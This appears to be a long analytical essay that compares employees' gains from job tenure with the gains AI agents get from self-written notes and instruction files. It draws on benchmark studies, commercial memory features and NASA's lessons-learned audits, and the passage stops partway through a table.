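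The result concerns recent practice rather than tenure, so a surgeon who seldom operates at a hospital might gain little from having worked there for years. Causation could also run the other way if surgeons choose to operate more often where their patients do well. Even so, this is stronger evidence of firm-specific skill than any of the wage studies provide, and it comes from a profession where people might expect skills to transfer easily between employers.

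Groysberg and Nanda (2004), in *Can They Take it With Them?*, studied research analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. When star analysts changed employers, their performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The later published version of *Can They Take It With Them?* breaks the result down by type of move:

| Type of move | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| To a firm with lesser capabilities, or without teammates | The most pronounced declines |
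| To a firm with equivalent capabilities | A decline lasting two years |
| To a firm with better capabilities, or with teammates | No significant decline |

The performance of stars who brought colleagues with them did not fall significantly. The decline that might be expected after an exceptional year at any firm would not alone explain this. The moves were not random, and a bank that hires a whole team may be choosing stronger people or giving them more support. Still, the pattern suggests that much of a star's performance depended on colleagues and on the firm. Groysberg (2011) later wrote that it is often the organisation that makes the individual successful.

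Of these results, the decline of about two years after moves between equivalent firms comes closest to measuring relearning, because these analysts had kept their general skill and had comparable resources. They may have spent some of that time learning where things were and how the new bank worked, and notes could have shortened this part. They may have spent the rest building new working relationships.

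### Nursing teams

Bartel, Beaulieu and colleagues (2014), in *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment*, studied whole teams in hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They measured general skill by nurses' education and unit-specific skill by nurses' experience on the unit. Both kinds of skill improved patients' outcomes.

A study linked the files of 907,993 patients to staff records from 151 units in 76 hospitals, according to *How do experienced, established nurse teams impact patient length-of-stay?* in Becker's Hospital Review. Each additional year of average tenure on a unit went with a 1.33% shorter stay. The researchers treat a shorter stay as a sign of better care because delays and mistakes keep patients in hospital longer.

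For a patient who would otherwise stay five days, a 1.33% reduction is about an hour and a half. If five days were the average stay, an extra year of tenure on every unit would have saved about 60,000 days of hospital care across the study. The gain for each patient is small, and it requires raising the tenure of a whole team, which is much harder than keeping one nurse for another year.

Bartel and colleagues also found that losing experienced nurses, bringing in new ones and using temporary contract nurses reduced productivity by more than the change in skill and experience could explain. An earlier version, *Human Capital and Organizational Performance*, associates contract nurses with worse outcomes for patients. Contract nurses are probably the closest human counterpart to a stateless agent in this research, since they know their profession but not the unit.

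A contract nurse could learn from good notes where the unit keeps its supplies and which doctor to call at night. The notes would be less useful in replacing the "rhythm and routines" of nurses who work together for years, as Patricia Stone, one of the researchers, put it to Medical Xpress (2014). The rest of the team holds part of that knowledge, because they know what to expect from a colleague and which tasks they can leave to that person. An agent that reads excellent notes is still unfamiliar to the people around it, unless they have worked with it before and its behaviour has stayed much the same.

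### What a substitute would have to replace

Tenure gives employees several things that an employer might also want from an agent. These overlap, so adding the percentages from these studies would not give a correct total, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Trust and authority are the hardest gains from tenure to find in the data. For example, a manager may let an expense clerk with ten years' service approve small claims without review. Windshield installers need little trust or authority of this kind. Nurses and analysts probably need more, but the studies do not separate it from the rest of their working relationships.

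| Component | Evidence from employees | Could text carry it? (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Task practice | Installers' output rose 53% in a year, as Shaw and Lazear found. Weiss found that production workers' gains ended after about six months. | Partly. Notes can give steps and warnings, but not speed or a trained eye. A model may already have much of the skill in its weights. |
| Local facts | Huckman and Pisano found that surgeons improved with recent practice at the same hospital. The link to familiarity with its assets is preliminary. | Mostly, if the agent notices the facts and keeps them up to date. |
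| Working relationships | Bartel and colleagues found that changes in nursing teams reduced productivity. Analysts who moved with teammates had no significant decline. | Only a little. A note can name the right person to ask, but cannot make that person willing to help. |
| Trust and authority | These studies do not measure either one separately. | No. A record of accurate work could persuade a manager to grant them. |
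| Match quality | In the first month, hourly paid installers who soon left produced 37% less than those who stayed. | No, but an employer can try several agents on the same work and keep the best. |
| Incentives | The same installers produced 18% more under piece rates. | Mostly irrelevant. Agents do not work for wages, though their training and instructions affect what they pursue. |

The mix of gains varies by job. An installer probably gains mostly practice at the task, which a text file could not give a robot that had never handled glass. Processing expense claims takes little physical skill but requires knowing many local facts, so notes should cover more of what a clerk learns. For a nurse in charge of a ward, even complete notes on the building, equipment and rules would leave out much of what colleagues rely on.

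Written notes could also help newcomers more than veterans. The installers and production workers made most of their gains within a year, and notes that removed a few months of slow work would be valuable in any job with high turnover. Wage studies can barely detect the judgment that comes with ten years' service, and output studies have mostly measured it in teams or in people who changed firms.

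## How much self-written memory improves later work

Shaw and Lazear compared windshield installers' later output with their output at the start of the job. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without its notes. Several research groups have done this since 2025. Notes usually helped, sometimes by a lot, but the gain depended on the model, what it wrote down, and how closely the later tasks resembled the earlier ones.

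### IBM's results on AppWorld

The most detailed figures come from IBM's study of altk-evolve, the system that merges equivalent lessons into guidelines. Jayaram and colleagues used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with 457 commands and data on about a hundred invented people. They had each model write and merge its own lessons from practice tasks, then tested it on 168 different tasks.

Task completion is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every check. Scenario completion is stricter. The 168 tasks cover 56 scenarios with three variants each, and a scenario counts only if the agent completes all three. An agent that got two out of three similar expense claims right would score 67% on task completion and zero on scenario completion. Scenario completion would be more useful to a manager deciding whether to stop checking the agent's claims.

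The table shows task completion when each model had all of its own guidelines in its context window. The last column is the share of failed tasks that became successes, after subtracting successes that became failures.

| Model | Without memory | With all guidelines | Number of guidelines | Net failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 207 | 38% |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 72 | 0% |
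| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 191 | 47% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% | 87 | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% | 199 | 19% |

DeepSeek's completed tasks rose from 134 to 150, and its scenario completion rose from 64.3% to 80.4%. On a harder set of tasks, it improved from 60.4% to 72.9%.

The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, did best with a selection of about 29 guidelines. It averaged 55.4% over two runs, completing seven more tasks than it did with all 199 guidelines. IBM had no spare tasks for choosing between set-ups, so it compared four of them on the test tasks, and the best score may partly reflect chance. The saving in tokens is more certain, from 166,000 per task with the full set to 116,000 with the selection.

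GLM-5 gained nothing. Jayaram and colleagues describe it as saturated, but saturation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 started higher and still improved a little. GLM-5 also had the fewest guidelines, and Gemma, which barely improved, had the next fewest. Perhaps these two models wrote down less that was useful, but five models are too few to tell.

### Chance differences between runs

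IBM ran its models with a fixed random seed and at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model choose the most likely token every time. Even so, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed from success to failure or back between identical DeepSeek runs, although the total number of successes hardly changed.

If each of those changes is equally likely to go either way, the difference between the totals of two identical runs has a standard deviation of

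$$\sqrt{32}\approx 5.7\ \text{tasks}$$

or 3.4 percentage points. IBM's rule of ignoring differences below about five tasks is therefore rather lenient. DeepSeek's gain of 16 tasks and gpt-oss's gain of 19 are each about three times the standard deviation, so chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.5's gain of five tasks could easily be luck. So could a gain of seven by Claude Opus 4.6, which IBM tested only with a compressed set of 12 guidelines.

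Repeated runs give firmer evidence. IBM ran its assistant CUGA with GLM-5.3-Flash on the 168 tasks, twice without memory and twice with 164 guidelines. It scored 87.5% and 88.1% without the guidelines, and 92.9% and 93.5% with them. When CUGA used GPT-4.1, three runs without guidelines averaged 71.0% and three with guidelines averaged 72.4%, a difference too small to mean much.

Memory also adds a source of variation that a stateless agent doesn't have, because a note written after one task can affect every later task. For example, if the expense agent's first claim comes from Research, the agent may apply the cost-code rule too widely. It is less likely to do so if a Sales claim has already gone through without a code.

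Ye and co-authors (2026) repeated runs of two self-improving methods and shuffled the order of the tasks. They found that results varied widely and depended on the order, according to Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (2026). IBM's main tests avoid this problem during testing because the guidelines were already fixed, but order matters whenever an agent learns as it works. When Zhang and colleagues tested ACE while it was learning, they gave every method the same shuffled list of tasks. This makes the comparison between methods fairer but doesn't show how much the scores would change with a different order.

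### Tasks the agent nearly got right

Jayaram and colleagues at IBM read hundreds of trajectories and concluded that the agents rarely failed for lack of knowledge. An agent would know that the user had a contact list but pick the wrong person from it, or it would return an answer when the task did not require one. They therefore advise companies to expect notes to help with tasks an agent almost completes, but not with tasks it cannot do at all.

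The scenario completion results fit this advice. DeepSeek completed 15 of the 16 medium-difficulty scenarios with its guidelines, up from 10 without them. On the 21 hardest scenarios, gpt-oss went from completing one to completing two.

The pattern is less clear when counting individual tasks. DeepSeek's 16 extra successes were one easy task, eight medium and seven hard. In its best run, gpt-oss gained nine easy tasks, ten medium and eight hard. On the harder test set, Claude Opus 4.6 improved most on easy tasks, from 73.6% to 95.8%. Notes helped with hard tasks, even for the weakest model, but did not make that model reliable at them. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

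### ACE's gains and the agent underneath

Zhang and colleagues' own tests of ACE, which keeps one long playbook, show larger gains than IBM's. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 and averaged its task and scenario completion scores on the standard and harder AppWorld sets. The average was 42.4% without a playbook. It rose to 59.4% when ACE had access to correct solutions during training, and to 57.2% when it did not. Task completion on the standard set alone rose from 63.7% to 76.2%.

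In finance, ACE raised the average score on two tests from 69.1% to 81.9% after training with correct answers. Most of the improvement came from the financial calculation test, where accuracy rose from 67.5% to 85.5%. The paper's abstract gives smaller gains, 10.6% for agents and 8.6% for finance, because it compares ACE with other methods of improving the context rather than with an agent that uses no such method.

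IBM ran ACE with DeepSeek-V3.2 on the standard tasks. ACE completed 80.4% of them, and IBM's own system, altk-evolve, completed 89.3%. This gap can't be attributed to the notes alone, because the two systems came with different agents, whose scores were already far apart before either had any notes. ACE's agent uses a different prompt template, with a slot for the playbook and longer worked examples.

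| System | Without memory | With memory | Gain in points | Tokens per task, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 72.0% | 80.4% | 8.4 | 634,000 |
| altk-evolve | 79.8% | 89.3% | 9.5 | 263,000 |

Of the 8.9-point gap between the final scores, 7.8 points were there from the start. Scenario completion rose by almost the same amount in both cases, 16.2 and 16.1 points. Jayaram and colleagues say they nearly published a misleading comparison, and they now keep the scaffold fixed when they compare memory systems. In their results, a different prompt template made almost as much difference as either store of lessons.

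IBM's approach uses fewer tokens, but the difference in cost is smaller than the difference in tokens, because a provider can keep a playbook's key-value cache and charge less for reading it again. When Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input tokens came from the cache, which cut the bill for input by 82.6%.

### Claude models answering database questions

Anthropic compared several generations of its Claude models on Continual Learning Bench, or CL-Bench, which tests whether AI systems improve with experience. In the part Anthropic used, Claude queries a database to answer a series of questions. After each attempt, it sees the correct answer and can write a note. Each question starts in a new session, and only a directory of notes carries over.

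*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* reports that memory raised the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838, that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833, and that of the older Claude Opus 5 from 0.564 to about 0.82.

*会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes how the models' notes differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of unchecked guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one document and began to mark which facts it had verified. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle of recording a failure, proposing a reason, testing it and writing a rule with the supporting evidence.

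Older models also often failed to read their notes. Sonnet 4.6 read its directory less than half the time before answering, while Sonnet 5 did so about nine times in ten without a reminder. Adding an instruction to read the notes first and then test any hypothesis nearly doubled Sonnet 4.6's score. Lorica reports a rise from 0.364 to 0.641 for an older model given more explicit instructions, which is probably the same experiment. If so, Sonnet 4.6 with notes and a reminder did about as well as the newest models without notes.

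Newer models therefore make better use of memory, up to a point. Opus 5 gained about 0.26, while the two 5.5 models gained less than 0.19 because they started higher and finished at nearly the same level. Notes add less as models get better at a task without them, and the largest gains may go to models that are able to learn from their mistakes but still make many.

When Anthropic told Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory. Daedalus writes lessons only after failures and still improved its agent, so the harm from this rule may depend on the setting. On the database questions, a correct answer may reveal something about the data that is needed to answer later questions. Opus 5's notes often contained answers to earlier questions as well as rules, and the scores do not show how much each contributed.

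These were generous conditions for learning, since the agent received the right answer after every question, which few workplaces provide.

### Puzzles that return with new grids

Continual-ARC, the set of grid puzzles that Lenton and colleagues used to compare notes with retrained weights, also shows how much agent software gains from its built-in memory. Each of its 25 puzzles returns seven times, so an agent has 175 chances to use its notes to lose fewer points on wrong answers and demonstrations.

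Three agent frameworks played the puzzles using the model GPT-6 Luna, with their memory features switched on. The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) reports that the notes they chose to keep saved at most 1.7 points, which is effectively nothing. One framework, prime-agent, never created its memory store in 600 sessions. Another, hermes-agent, had its notes delivered to the model on practically every return visit, but they contained general advice that did not help it solve a particular puzzle any faster.

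On 46 of its return visits, hermes-agent received notes that named the puzzle it was working on. It solved 52% of those puzzles and used 72.7% of its budget, compared with 81% solved and 37.8% of the budget on the other 129 visits. The notes may have misled it, or it may have written specific notes mostly about the puzzles it found hardest, in which case the poor results would be weak evidence about the notes' effect. Better evidence of harm is that, at its lowest effort setting, the agent ran code 2.7 times per puzzle with memory on and 15.4 times with memory off, so it seems to have put less work into puzzles when it had notes to read.

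When the researchers told the same frameworks to save one working program for each puzzle, the savings rose to between 17% and 62% of what memory could have saved. An agent can run a saved program on the new grid, but if it has only a reminder to look for patterns, it still has to work out the whole solution.

A good note also helps only if the model sees it. Lorica describes a framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but chose which six entries to show before it had seen the task. When a puzzle came up again and its rule was available, the rule was among those shown only 40 times out of 154, or 26%. Six rules picked at random from 25 would have included the right one 24% of the time. The expense agent would have the same problem if it had to choose which notes to read before knowing which department the claim came from.

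### Comparison with a human learning curve

Safelite's installers fitted roughly two windshields a day, so they did several hundred jobs in their first year. Few tests of agent memory are that long. DeepSeek's guidelines came from 147 runs, and Continual-ARC has 200 rounds.

Gains tend to shrink as agents add more to their memory. ACE's average AppWorld score rose by 14.4 points after one pass through the training tasks and by 17.0 points with up to five. In IBM's results, the 47 guidelines that DeepSeek had derived more than once raised its score by 5.9 points, and the other 144 added 3.6. A one-off lesson therefore added about a fifth as much, on average, as a recurring one, but still took up space in every run. With Daedalus, more practice eventually made the merged store worse.

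Learning may also continue for longer when the tasks are new. Starting with an empty playbook and learning on the job, ACE gained 4.2 points over the 168 standard tasks and 19.9 points over the 417 harder ones. The longer list gave it more chances to learn, but its starting score on the harder tasks was also much lower, so length may explain only part of the difference.

Anthropic's experiment with a wiki of company documents comes closest to a long learning curve. As the number of sessions that agents spent building the wiki rose from 2 to 128, the share of grading criteria that Claude met using only the wiki rose from 13% to 48%, or about six points per doubling. 机器之心 compares the early wiki to a new employee and the later one to a veteran. But when Claude could also search the documents, the same increase in sessions raised its score only from 54% to 61%. The agents were also studying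 documents that people had written, which is closer to reading a company's files than to doing its work.

Like a person's learning curve, these curves rise quickly and then slow. The studies differ more in how much carried over to new tasks. IBM's test tasks were new to the agent but used the same apps as the practice tasks, so a lesson about reading every page of results still applied. In Continual-ARC, new puzzles shared only a general format with the old ones, and notes barely helped. Economists would expect this pattern from firm-specific human capital, such as a surgeon's familiarity with a particular hospital.

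Employees also gain skills they can use in other jobs, so an expense clerk who moves to payroll would probably learn the work faster than a beginner. So far, agents have shown little such transfer from notes alone. They may need less of it, because training has already given them a broad range of skills.

### Long sequences of office work

AppWorld's tasks are more like a personal assistant's errands than a job. IBM also tested CUGA on 40 retail tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. Average accuracy across three trials rose from 51.7% to 55.8%, and the share of tasks the agent got right in all three rose from 27.5% to 32.5%. Each gain amounts to about two tasks. Tablan and colleagues' bank requests are also realistic, but their agents only repeated the same requests and received reliable corrections.

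Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* comes closer to a changing workplace. It has 802 tasks, some of them business operations, arranged in 17 sequences of several stages. At each stage the agent receives more tools, written skills or specialist agents to call on. Letting the agent keep its experience from stage to stage did not consistently help. In a separate version of the test, where it kept nothing, having more options could make it worse at tasks it had already solved, by as much as 34.7% when the researchers added specialist agents.

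The sequences average about 47 tasks, which a busy clerk might finish in a few days. None of these studies follows an agent through hundreds of varied tasks for one employer, with rules that change and corrections that arrive weeks late or never. A fair comparison with job tenure would also need a second copy of the agent that does the same work over the same months but has its memory wiped after every task.

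## Instruction files and memory in commercial agents

Companies already sell agents that carry notes from one session to the next. As of late 2026, the main products rely on instruction files that people write, notes that coding agents write for themselves, and an assistant's memory of its user. Researchers have tested instruction files on real programming tasks, and GitHub has tested its agents' notes on its customers.

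The table compares the products using the companies' documentation, which changes often. The Codex entry reflects May 2026, and the others reflect the autumn.

| Memory | Who writes it | When the agent reads it | Who else can use it | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a project | People, sometimes starting from an agent's draft | At the start of every session | Everyone working on the project | Edit the file |
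| Claude Code's auto memory | Claude | An index at the start, other notes when needed | Nobody, because it stays on one computer | Edit or delete the files |
| Codex memories | Codex, in the background | In later sessions | Nobody, because they stay on one computer | Users can turn memories off, but OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits |
| Copilot's repository facts | Copilot | The most recent ones at the start | Everyone with access to the repository and to Copilot Memory | An owner can delete them, and GitHub deletes unused ones after 28 days |
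| ChatGPT's memory | ChatGPT, or the user by request | When it seems relevant | Nobody | Delete the memory and the chat it came from |
| Claude's memory in chat | Claude, or the user by request | In new chats and cloud tasks | Nobody | Delete the topic in settings |

### Instruction files

An instruction file is ordinary text in a project's repository, the folder that holds its code and change history. AGENTS.md, the format that most coding agents share, has no required sections. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories that contain such a file.

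Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads its instructions from CLAUDE.md and by default reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md. Anthropic suggests adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when a new teammate would need the same information. It recommends fewer than 200 lines per file, because Claude follows longer files less reliably. Large projects can have several files. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, joins them from the top folder down, so the instructions nearest the current work come last and override the others.

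Because the instruction file is stored with the code, a team can review changes to it as they would changes to the code, and everyone's agent reads the same version. An agent can still ignore the file. Anthropic advises teams to use a script that runs automatically for anything that must happen every time.

### Notes that coding agents write

Claude Code's auto memory is on by default. Claude records the user's role and preferences, corrections it receives, decisions and deadlines that can't be learned from the code, and where to find information outside the project. It skips anything it could work out from the code, including file paths and bug fixes. In April 2026, Anthropic still listed build commands and debugging insights among the uses of auto memory, so the company seems to have since narrowed what Claude should keep.

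The index file, MEMORY.md, points to the individual notes. Claude receives only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index at the start of a session, and Claude Code prompts Claude to shorten the index if it grows past that. The notes never leave the computer, so one developer's Claude cannot learn from a mistake that a colleague's Claude made. Keeping the notes local gives up the ease of copying that makes written notes attractive.

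Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then extracts notes from it and consolidates them in the background. The feature was off by default in May 2026. OpenAI's *Memories* tells teams to use AGENTS.md, rather than memory, for any rule that must always apply. Since August, an optional feature for Macs has turned clicks, keystrokes and switches between apps into memory files for ChatGPT and Codex, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Computer History* (2026).

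GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many companies keep their code, stores Copilot's notes in the cloud. Copilot Memory keeps a user's preferences private but shares facts about a repository with other people who work on it. It is on by default for individual subscribers, but companies have to enable it for their staff. An administrator can switch it off for one repository. That stops Copilot from storing or reading facts there but does not delete existing ones, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

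### Assistants' memory of the user

ChatGPT and the Claude app mostly build user profiles, but some of what they store also helps with work. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes, as one example, a user who explains in chat how their team defines its metrics. Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks, then applies those definitions in every quarterly review it prepares.

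ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI uses a background process called dreaming to pick out useful information from old chats. OpenAI reports that factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. These figures don't measure how well ChatGPT performs tasks.

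In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat can leave behind the memories that came from it. To remove something from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any copy in a file or connected app. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, according to its *Memory in ChatGPT*. Employers can turn off Claude's memory for the whole organisation, but this does not delete what Claude has stored, and they cannot edit an individual's entries, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

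Companies that build their own agents on Claude can use Anthropic's memory tool, which leaves them to store the files and decide when notes expire. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that the tool, combined with a feature that clears old results from the context window, improved performance on long, complex searches by 39%. Clearing old results alone improved it by 29%, so adding the memory tool raised performance about 8% above that level. Much of this gain may have come from notes on the search in progress.

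### A Copilot memory from storage to deletion

GitHub illustrates Copilot Memory with a project that records its version number in three places. While reviewing a pull request (a proposed set of changes to the code), Copilot notices that an experienced developer has updated the number in the client software, the server and the documentation together. It stores the fact that the three must match, because a mismatch can cause failures or subtle bugs, and cites the exact lines, such as line 12 of the client's file of constants.

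When someone next starts a session on that repository, Copilot receives the most recent facts. Before relying on this one, it opens the cited lines in the current branch, the version of the code that the person is working on. If the lines still support the fact, Copilot can apply it, for example by warning a newer developer who has updated the number in only one place. If the team has moved the number to a single shared file, the cited lines no longer support the fact, and Copilot should store a corrected one.

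GitHub considered having a separate service tidy the stored facts in the background, but judged that this would be expensive and would still leave differences between branches to sort out. Instead, Copilot checks a fact when it uses it, which takes only a few quick reads. The check matters because Copilot can learn facts from pull requests that the team later rejected. GitHub tested the check by planting false memories.

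The check tests the evidence for a rule better than it tests the rule itself. Copilot can confirm that three lines contain the same number, but it inferred from one developer's behaviour that they must always match. Facts about customers, budgets or people may have no line of code to cite.

GitHub deletes a fact after 28 days without use, though the timer can restart whenever Copilot successfully checks and uses it. A project that changes its version number every three months could therefore lose this fact between releases. A repository owner can delete the fact sooner. Asking Copilot to forget it only casts a vote against it, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*.

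### GitHub's test on pull requests

In an A/B test by GitHub, developers merged (accepted into the project) 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it did not. In a second test, positive feedback on Copilot's code reviews rose from 75% to 77% with memory.

GitHub gave a p-value below 0.00001 for both results, meaning that a difference this large would almost never arise by chance if memory had no effect. It did not publish the number of pull requests, but the p-value implies a minimum. If the two groups were equal in size and the pull requests were independent, each group needed about

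$$n\approx\frac{2p(1-p)z^2}{d^2}=\frac{2\times0.865\times0.135\times4.42^2}{0.07^2}\approx 930$$

where p is the average merge rate, d is the difference between the groups, and z is the number of standard errors that corresponds to the p-value. This makes it a fairly large trial, and its subjects were developers doing their ordinary work, which no benchmark can offer.

A merge shows that someone with authority over the code found the change acceptable, so it reflects things that automated tests miss, such as whether the code follows the team's conventions. It does not show that the code was correct, how much a person had to fix before accepting it, or whether it caused problems a month later. A reviewer might also approve a change more readily because it looks familiar.

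GitHub compares Copilot Memory to a developer whose work steadily improves with time in a codebase. The test supports only part of that comparison, because it measured merge rates with and without memory. GitHub has not reported whether the rate keeps rising as Copilot stores more facts about a repository.

### The ETH Zurich study of AGENTS.md

Gloaguen and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, gave coding agents real tasks with and without instruction files. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written such a file, and added 300 from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set drawn from popular repositories without instruction files. Each agent attempted each task once and succeeded if its code passed every test.

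The agents worked on the 138 tasks with no file, the developers' file, or one they had generated beforehand by examining the repository. The table shows their success rates.

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
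| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Early accounts of the study said that instruction files lowered success. In the latest version, success with generated files (p = 0.37) or the developers' files (p = 0.21) did not differ significantly from success with no file. On SWE-bench Lite, generated files lowered the average by half a point (p = 0.87).

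The developers' files beat the generated ones by about four points (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence, because the researchers made four such comparisons and a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.0125.

The effect on cost is much clearer. Generated files raised it by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the other tasks, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%. The agents paid attention to the instructions. They used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, but this extra work did not lead to more solved tasks. Descriptions of how a repository was organised did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

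Gloaguen and colleagues then deleted the repositories' other documentation and repeated the test without Claude Code. Generated files now improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. This suggests that the generated files had helped little before mainly because they repeated documentation the agent could already read.

Files from stronger models were not reliably better. They helped two weaker models on SWE-bench Lite but hurt them on the other tasks, which is some evidence against Jay's expectation that better models will write better notes. However, the agents generated these files by reading a repository, not by working in it, and exploration alone did not produce useful lessons in Daedalus either. The study provides little evidence about notes that an agent writes after making a mistake.

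### A second test with Claude Code and Codex

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment in July with newer models. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex attempted 17, three times under each of three conditions, for 288 scored runs. Depending on the condition, the agents had no instructions, the whole AGENTS.md file in every session, or a set of topic pages they could open when needed.

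Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without instructions and 55.6% with either the file or the topic pages. Codex succeeded in 58.8% without instructions, 56.9% with the file and 52.9% with the topic pages. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Khatri estimates that an experiment with 17 tasks would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

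Khatri examined attempts that had failed only a few tests and found none that failed because of a missing fact. In one attempt, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Codex failed this task under all three conditions, and on one attempt without instructions it passed 109 tests and failed one.

A single line did change how Claude Code worked on opshin, a compiler whose AGENTS.md warns that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the file and 1.67 times with the topic page, and each attempt was more than ten minutes shorter. The result is only suggestive, because just five tasks came from opshin and Codex showed no such saving. Still, it is a good example of a newcomer wasting time by not knowing something that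 anyone who had worked there for a week would know.

### Local rules and repeated information

Other research has found that instruction files save time. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, describes a study by Lulla and colleagues of 124 tasks in 10 repositories, where the median run was 28.64% shorter with the file and produced 16.58% fewer tokens. The study focused on efficiency and did not fully evaluate whether the code was correct. Its results conflict with the extra steps and cost that Gloaguen and colleagues measured. The two studies used different agents, repositories and measures, and no one has yet run both sets of tasks under the same conditions.

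The contents of the files probably explain part of the disagreement. A description of the folders uses tokens on information an agent would have found anyway. A warning about a slow test saves time because the agent would otherwise have to run the test to discover the problem. Kearns gives the example of Kubo, a project in the programming language Go, whose file includes an instruction to use the command "make build" instead of the usual "go build". The usual command leaves out settings that Kubo needs, so even an experienced Go programmer could reasonably choose the wrong one.

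The expense agent's cost-code rule is of this kind, since an agent would not know it from general skill alone. Anthropic also favours such rules. A checkup command in Claude Code now proposes cutting folder layouts and architecture overviews from CLAUDE.md while keeping pitfalls, reasons and unusual conventions.

Tests of finished code may also understate the benefit of these files. A program can pass every test while breaking the team's naming rules, and a reviewer might reject it for that. This could be one reason GitHub saw more merges with memory while the ETH Zurich study found no significant gain. Copilot's facts also came from work on the same repository, like the lessons that helped IBM's agents on AppWorld, whereas an instruction file covers what its writer thought of in advance.

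GitHub and Anthropic have made nearly opposite choices about what an agent should write down. Copilot keeps facts about a repository that are easy to check against the code, but an agent is more likely to be able to find these for itself. Claude Code keeps what the code does not show, such as a deadline or the reason for a decision. That is closer to what a long-serving colleague knows, but Claude cannot use the code to check whether it is out of date.

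## Whether stored lessons get used: NASA and the military

AI agents have kept notes for later runs for only a few years. The US Army has had a lessons programme since 1986, and NASA since 1992. After a mission or exercise, staff write down what went well or badly so that people who weren't there can learn from it. These programmes are the closest human precedent for an agent's memory store, and government auditors have checked several times whether anyone used the lessons.

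### How a lesson entered NASA's database

NASA's Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) began on paper and moved online in 1994. The agency wanted each lesson to be factually correct, to matter for operations, and to identify a specific design, process or decision that would prevent a failure or repeat a success.

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA’s Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) describes the route an entry had to take under rules from 2005:

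1. Someone submitted a lesson, or a committee at one of NASA's centres identified one.
2. The committee checked it, with an expert's help if necessary, and added a recommendation.
3. The committee's manager cleared it for export-control, patent, legal and public-affairs problems.
4. A manager at headquarters reviewed it.
5. A curator uploaded it to the database.
6. Staff were supposed to work the recommendation into NASA's own documents and training.

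Most agents' lessons get far less checking than this. ReasoningBank, for example, stores whatever its model writes. But NASA's process was slow and expensive. From 2006 to 2010, the agency spent about $2.9 million on the system and added 178 lessons, or roughly $16,000 per lesson, although some of the money paid for related work. NASA added 265 lessons in the six years from 2005, while IBM's DeepSeek agent wrote 290 from 147 runs.

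More funding did not bring in more lessons. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 over three years and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000, part of it for agency-wide work, and contributed five. The laboratory was the only centre to contribute steadily, perhaps because it had its own lessons process that applied to all its projects.

### Two surveys of NASA managers

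GAO's *NASA* (2002) is an audit by what is now the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. It followed the loss of two Mars spacecraft in 1999. In the summer of 2001, the auditors sent an online questionnaire to all 192 of NASA's programme and project managers. Ten years later, the Inspector General's staff surveyed the managers of science and space-flight projects launched between January 2005 and May 2011.

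| | GAO survey, 2001 | Inspector General's survey, about 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 115 of 192 managers | Managers of 28 of 32 projects |
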